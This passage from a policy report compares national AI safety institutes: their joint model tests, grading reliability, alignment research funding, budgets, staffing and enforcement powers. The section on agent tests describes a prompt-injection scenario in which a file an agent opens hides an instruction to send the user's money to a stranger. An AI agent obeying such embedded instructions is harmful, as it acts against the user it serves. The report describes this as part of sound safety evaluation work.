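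| July 2025 | Singapore for leaks and fraud; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | AI agents |

For the pilot, the three leading institutes used public benchmarks to test Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They met weekly in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but this mattered little because the institutes wanted to compare their methods.

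For the school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model answered 89.9 per cent of the problems correctly in Singapore's test, 94.8 per cent in the United Kingdom's and 96.4 per cent in the United States'. The teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. Software can mark a correct answer wrong if, for example, the answer key has "1200" and the model writes "1,200". After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

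In the reading test, the model had to answer questions about a text and recognise when the text did not contain the answer. The three teams deliberately ran the test differently. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two gave basic instructions.

| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after corrections | Reading score |
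|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The American reading score is closer to the best the model can do, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get. Both are useful but not comparable. If the two institutes had tested different models, a government could have mistaken the gap of more than nine points for a difference in the models' ability. The pilot therefore supports the proposal by Cohere's Melika Carroll for common methods before governments accept each other's tests.

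The American institute ran the language test alone. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Tests in more languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in English and nine other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate chapters on languages including French, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tests and wrote the instructions for reviewers, while other members translated questions and checked answers in languages they knew. A separate part, led by the United Kingdom, covered cybersecurity.

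An AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers then checked the grades. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers and the model disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu.

### Tests of agents

The third exercise dealt with AI agents. For the part on leaks and fraud, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task:

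- A user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should do the task and ignore the instruction.
- A user makes an ordinary request that could go wrong. For example, one of the tweets the user wants to post contains a password. The agent should leave the password out or ask what to do.

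The testers replaced email, banking and other tools with simulations so no agent could do real damage. They tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models as judges. People then reviewed each agent's reasoning and actions as well as the final result.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40 per cent in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best result was about 99 per cent. The pass rate measures skill as well as safety, because an agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or, in the third kind of task, by being unable to use the tools.

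The dataset also had far fewer different tasks than its total of about 1,500. The sources that Seah and colleagues list add up to 158 tasks, and the rest are translations of these into the other eight languages. With 158 tasks, a pass rate of 40 per cent for one model in one language has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

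The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks on average, and were more lenient in most languages. The results suggest that people still have to read the full record of an agent's actions, which takes much longer than grading a single answer and is a burden for small institutes.

In the cybersecurity part of the third joint testing exercise, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two openly available models on hacking tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the Office's role. The Office's staff were running technical evaluations a year before it could compel a company to give it access to a model.

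The testers let each agent use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Doubling the limit produced almost no more successes. Evaluators usually pay by the token, so a short trial to find a sensible limit can save a lot of money, although a more capable model might benefit more from a higher limit. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

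### Who ran the tests and who paid

The official accounts of the pilot and the third exercise list no costs or funders. Each member presumably paid for its own staff and computing. If so, Singapore and the United Kingdom spent the most, since they led parts of all three exercises and ran many of the tests.

Adan and colleagues went through the published records to see what each member had done. Their results for the six bodies, with the United Kingdom for comparison, are as follows:

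| Body | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The record of the pilot lists only its three leaders, so other members may have done more than the table shows. Canada translated questions, reviewed answers and analysed results, but has no recorded role in running models. It may have chosen this work, which needs little computing power. Kenya similarly wrote ten new tasks on phishing and impersonation for the agent test, and Singapore ran them.

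Joint testing gives a small institute results it could not afford to produce alone. But Adan and colleagues argue that taking part does not give a member the means to repeat a test or decide what to study next. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya had no control over the judges. To check a new model in its own language, an institute would need its own computers and grading software, or an agreement to use another member's.

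### From joint tests to written guidance

Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole Network up to November 2026. The later test of whether agents leak data involved only Singapore and South Korea. The Network has instead moved towards guidance, which is cheaper to produce and can help evaluators outside its ten members.

The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The document is for outside organisations that test models with existing questions and automatic grading. It advises them to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, to compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements, and to adjust the instructions when they want to find out the most a model can do. These recommendations address the problems that the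 joint tests exposed.

The document does not cover attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, or most of the special problems of testing agents, though members plan to address agents in future guidance. It advises evaluators with little money to balance the number of questions and repetitions against the cost, but does not say whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice.

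France's INESIA addressed limited resources in a separate paper. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA recommends that evaluators first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. It then recommends starting with a quick test and investigating further only if that test finds something. This is sensible advice for most of the six bodies, but a quick test can miss rare failures.

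### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a more centralised arrangement run by the British institute, has over three times the $11.27 million pledged for synthetic content. It funds alignment research and is not a Network programme, although three Network members, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, contribute. It began in July 2025 with £15.9 million ($21 million), according to the Government of Canada (2025), and has since grown to more than £27 million ($36 million).

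Most of the increase came in February 2026, when the institute announced new partners and £12 million ($16 million) in additional funding. OpenAI provided £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the new total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other contributors include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. The government does not say how much the British institute contributed.

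Canada promised up to C$1 million (US$720,000), about 2 per cent of the total. CIFAR, which manages the contribution, reserved it for Canadian research and has announced four grants worth C$660,000 (US$475,000). The fund is only partly pooled, since at least one contributor decides which country's researchers receive its money. Amazon also offered up to £5 million (US$6.7 million) in cloud computing credits. CIFAR said these were on top of the original cash fund, but it is unclear whether the £27 million includes them.

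UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. It funded 60 projects in eight countries, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million ($67,000 to $1.3 million). If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000 ($603,000), about five times what CIFAR gave each of its four projects.

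The projects come from many fields. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them, both in ordinary language.

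Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. The announcements do not cover how the institute handled this conflict of interest or whether the advisers had any say in the grants. The money from AI companies is a larger concern, because the British institute tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the fund's contributors. The grants pay for general research rather than tests of a particular product, which reduces the risk. Even so, the institute could more easily show its independence if it published what each company gave and any conditions attached.

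The fund's main advantages over the synthetic-content pledges are a single organiser, an open competition and a public list of recipients, but its future isn't guaranteed either. In February 2026 the British government expected a second round to open that summer. By August applications were closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still planned other academic grants.

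## The six bodies compared: money, staff and output

Only South Korea's institute has a known regular budget that covers a single year and that institute alone. The other sums cover several years, an unstated period, a one-off programme or a larger organisation. In the table, "high" confidence means an official figure matches both the body and the period. "Medium" means the scope is unclear or the figure is old, and "low" means the figure rests on an inference or an unexplained source. An empty cell means the figure is unknown, not zero.

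| Body | Latest budget | Type | Yearly average | Confidence in budget | Latest staff figure | Type | Confidence in staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million ($55 million) | Initial funding, period not stated | €11.6 million ($13.7 million), if it covers 2024–2027 | Low | 145 | Whole Office, July 2026 | High |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) | Supplementary budget, fiscal 2025 | | Medium | About 30 | Full-time and part-time staff, March 2026 | Medium |
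| South Korea | 8.9 billion won ($6.0 million) | Annual budget, 2026 | 8.9 billion won ($6.0 million) | High | About 30 | Researchers at a workshop, January 2026 | Low |
| Canada | C$50 million (US$36 million), plus C$50 million promised in June 2026 | Five-year envelope; period of the second sum not stated | C$10 million (US$7.2 million), first sum only | High for the first sum, medium for the second | | | |
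| Singapore | S$50 million (US$37 million) | Five-year grant to the whole Digital Trust Centre | S$10 million (US$7.4 million), whole centre | Medium | | | |
| France | €13.5 million ($16 million) | Research programme, probably linked to INESIA; period not stated | | Low | | | |

The EU's figure of 145 comes from a Commission official, who gave it to Soares at the end of July. It excludes the 38 additional posts that await the 2027 budget. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, published by the Cypriot news outlet Politis, reports that about 40 contract positions should open during 2027 in the two units that enforce the rules for advanced models. These are very probably the same posts, so the Office is unlikely to reach 180 people before 2027.

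### Conversions and ratios

The European average is €11.6 million a year (€46.5 million over four years), or $13.7 million at $1.18 to the euro. The choice of period affects this average far more than the exchange rate does. If the money covered only two years, the average would be $27.4 million, whereas a 5 per cent change in the euro would move the four-year average by $0.7 million.

Wage differences limit the comparison even when the conversion is right. At the Commission's own rates, Canada's US$7.2 million a year would pay for about 60 contract agents or 32 permanent officials. The institutes' budgets may also leave out costs that their host organisations bear. ETRI may pay some of the South Korean institute's salaries and overheads, and the four members of France's INESIA pay their own staff. Nor do budgets show the free access to models and computing that AI developers provide.

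Canada's yearly average is about a fifth higher than South Korea's budget. But Canada has committed C$27 million of its first C$50 million to CIFAR, mostly outside the government. The rest, for the institute's office and the National Research Council, averages US$3.3 million a year, little more than half of South Korea's budget. Britain's planned base of £60 million (US$80 million) a year is about 13 times South Korea's budget and 11 times Canada's average, excluding the additional £120 million.

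The budget figures in the table, which cover different periods, add up to about $245 million. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of the €109 billion ($129 billion) in private AI investment that the French president announced for France alone in February 2025, a figure recorded by the French National Assembly.

### Money per person

Dividing money by staff makes sense only if both figures cover the same activity and period. They do in the Commission's plan for the Digital Omnibus, which sets aside €4.9 million in 2027 for 48 contract agents and secondees, or about €102,000 ($120,000) each.

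Britain's budget and staff figures also match fairly well. The institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and about 250 staff in August 2025, which comes to £264,000 ($354,000) per person. This is about three times the Brussels figure, but it covers total spending, presumably including computing and outside research, so it can't be used to compare salaries. South Korea's figure is about $200,000 per person, but its headcount is too uncertain for a close comparison.

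For Japan, the same division does not show what it costs to employ an evaluator. Dividing ¥8.8 billion by the 31 people that the Cabinet Office counted in April 2026 gives ¥284 million ($1.9 million) each, while dividing the earlier ¥380 million by the same headcount gives ¥12 million ($82,000). The larger sum includes tools, datasets and research on robots at another organisation, and the headcount includes people with second jobs.

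Budget per employee can still help check a doubtful budget figure. The EU's €46.5 million, spread over four years and 145 people, comes to about €80,000 ($94,000) per person per year. The Commission budgets more than that for a contract agent and more than twice as much for an official. The €46.5 million therefore cannot be the full cost of the present Office, though it may have been enough for the 100 people originally planned.

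### Earlier comparisons

Two comparisons from 2024 are still useful if read with later figures, because several of their entries are out of date. CSIS found that most institutes had annual budgets of around $10 million. This was a fair guide to the scale, as the four yearly averages in the table range from $6.0 million to $13.7 million, although the European and Singaporean sums also cover other work. The Centre for Future Generations correctly listed Canada's C$50 million as covering 2024 to 2029.

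| Statement in 2024 | Later information |
|---|---|
| Britain had £100 million, with funding secured until 2030 (Centre for Future Generations) | A planned £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million over an unstated period |
| Japan's funding was unclear (Centre for Future Generations) | ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, then ¥8.8 billion from the next |
| France had an evaluation centre run by Inria and LNE (Centre for Future Generations) | INESIA, with four members, since January 2025 |
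| The US government had requested $47.7 million more for its institute and related AI work (CSIS) | A budget of about $10 million for the US center in 2026 |
| The EU AI Office's safety unit would probably have about 50 staff (CSIS) | 38 in July 2026 |

Only 38 of the 53 posts in the Omnibus plan are additional, although MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described all 53 as additional.

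### Work done

The next table covers publicly documented work, so secret tests would not appear. An empty cell means that no such work is known. The entries do not have equal value, since a guide may take a few people several weeks, while a serious study of biological risk may take months.

| Body | Guidance | Research funding | Evaluation tools | Joint tests by the International Network | Independent tests of leading models | Enforcement |
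|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Code of Practice; templates and notices | Tender worth up to €9.08 million, mainly for evaluations | Contractors are to build private tests | Took part in two; ran models in one | None announced | Requests to more than 30 companies; no known fine |
| Japan | Guides on safety, red-teaming and data quality | Robot-safety research planned at AIST | Free software and test data | Took part in two; co-led one | | No powers |
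| South Korea | Forecasts and a Korean edition of the international safety report | $1.8 million a year pledged for synthetic content | Platform for testing models | Took part in two | 42 Korean and foreign models; few detailed results | No powers of its own |
| Canada | Advice on reporting evaluations | About C$4.1 million for 24 projects | Projects at the National Research Council | Took part in two; no recorded role in running models | The Vector Institute compared 11 models | No powers |
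| Singapore | Workshops and training | | Moonshot, an open-source toolkit | Helped lead all three | At least one by 2024 | No powers |
| France | Paper on evaluation with limited resources | €13.5 million programme, probably linked to INESIA | Public leaderboard planned | Took part in two; ran models in one | | No powers; supports regulators |

The entry on Singapore's independent tests comes from the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre credited Singapore with red-teaming a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) and cited this as evidence that an institute formed from an existing organisation could start quickly.

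All six bodies have taken part in joint tests, so membership of the International Network explains little of the difference between them. They differ most in independent testing, research funding and enforcement. Six bodies are too few for a statistical test, especially when some budgets and most staff figures are uncertain, but individual cases can still show where an explanation fails.

### Does money decide output?

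Japan's Cabinet Office argues that a shortage of staff and money left the Japanese institute producing only guides for companies. The example of Britain, whose institute has far more money than any of the six and more than 100 technical staff, supports this argument. According to Uuk, The New York Times reported in September 2026, after more than 20 interviews about AI policy, that limits on staff and budgets had hampered enforcement of the EU's AI Act. In South Korea, a shortage of computing power limits which models the institute can run on its own servers.

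The Cabinet Office's comparison lists about 30 staff and a budget of $10 million for the US center, which had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Japan's institute had 31 staff but no such agreement. The US budget was four times Japan's ¥380 million, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an institute evidently does not need Britain's budget or hundreds of employees to begin testing leading models.

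South Korea and Canada also weaken the case, because they spent similar sums on different things. South Korea's institute tested 42 models in 16 months, while Canada, with a slightly higher average budget, put more than half of its money into a research programme.

More money can also be slow to produce results. By March 2026, two years into Canada's five-year plan, CIFAR had announced awards worth only about 15 per cent of its allocation. Japan's new supplementary budget is about 23 times the previous one, yet the economy ministry's targets for March 2027 total only six products. The ministry manages only part of the money, but its targets do not suggest that output will grow nearly that much.

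### Is recruitment the tighter limit?

At first sight, the European case supports this explanation. The Office took about two years to reach the 140 staff that the Commission had announced for June 2024. About half a year after June 2024, Voss counted around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on implementing the AI Act, in an article calling for a much larger Office. The Commission had set its target and arranged the funding in 2024, so a lack of money cannot be the only cause of the delay.

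Britain recruited much faster. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI laboratories within 81 days of its founding. Transformer attributed the EU's hiring difficulties to pay, slow procedures and nationality rules. A larger budget would not let the AI Office exceed the EU pay scale or hire a Canadian as a member of staff. Japan's institute has also described civil-service pay and conditions as an obstacle to hiring.

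Recruitment explains less about the EU's position in late 2026. The Office's 38 additional posts depend on the 2027 budget procedure and do not yet exist, so it cannot fill them. The two enforcement units have also grown, to 72 people in July 2026 by the Commission official's count, compared with the 30 or so whom Voss counted on the AI Act at the end of 2024. Voss may have counted a different group of staff, but an increase this large suggests that the Office was able to recruit.

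Outside contracts and grants partly make up for a shortage of staff in the EU and Canada. Evidence of a recruitment problem comes mainly from the EU and Japan. South Korea has six evaluators, which suggests a shortage of either posts or candidates. Too little is known about vacancies in Canada, Singapore and France to judge whether they have trouble recruiting.

### Do mandate and legal power matter more than size?

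The type of work a body does depends largely on its mandate. Canada gave its institute a research programme, so the institute funds research. Singapore chose a university centre, which studies testing methods. The EU made its Office a regulator, so it writes codes and investigates companies. A wide mandate can also leave even a large body with few staff for each task. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the EU AI Office, which helps explain why only 38 of its 145 people work in the safety unit.

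The clearest evidence that legal power matters comes from the EU AI Office before and after August 2026, when its new powers took effect. It had roughly the same number of staff in spring as in summer, but its spring talks with Anthropic about the Mythos model made little progress. Three weeks after the powers took effect, it sent formal requests to model providers, as Mätzler reported. The Office had prepared for enforcement in the meantime, and the summer's security incidents increased the pressure to act, but it could not have compelled an answer without the new powers.

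*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that the Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to its source code. It can also hold a structured dialogue with a company, after which the Commission may make the company's promises legally binding. The maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion ($10.6 billion), while the maximum under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won ($20,000).

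The Office's powers have not yet led to a known fine or completed model evaluation. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, whose main duties for large online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though it had more staff for that law and long experience of competition cases. The lack of an AI Act fine after four months is therefore weak evidence that the powers do not work.

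Political decisions can also limit a regulator. The New York Times reported that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to strengthen AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. Hiring more evaluators would not settle that question or the dispute over whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models.

Institutes can gain access to models without legal power. Britain and the United States did so through agreements with developers, and some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose the British institute because it did the best work. South Korea's institute has no enforcement powers but has tested many released models.

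Mandate and legal power best explain what each body does, while money and recruitment have more influence on how much it can do and how quickly. To test unreleased models regularly, Japan or Canada would need agreements with developers or a law that compels access, as well as evaluators whose work the companies respect.
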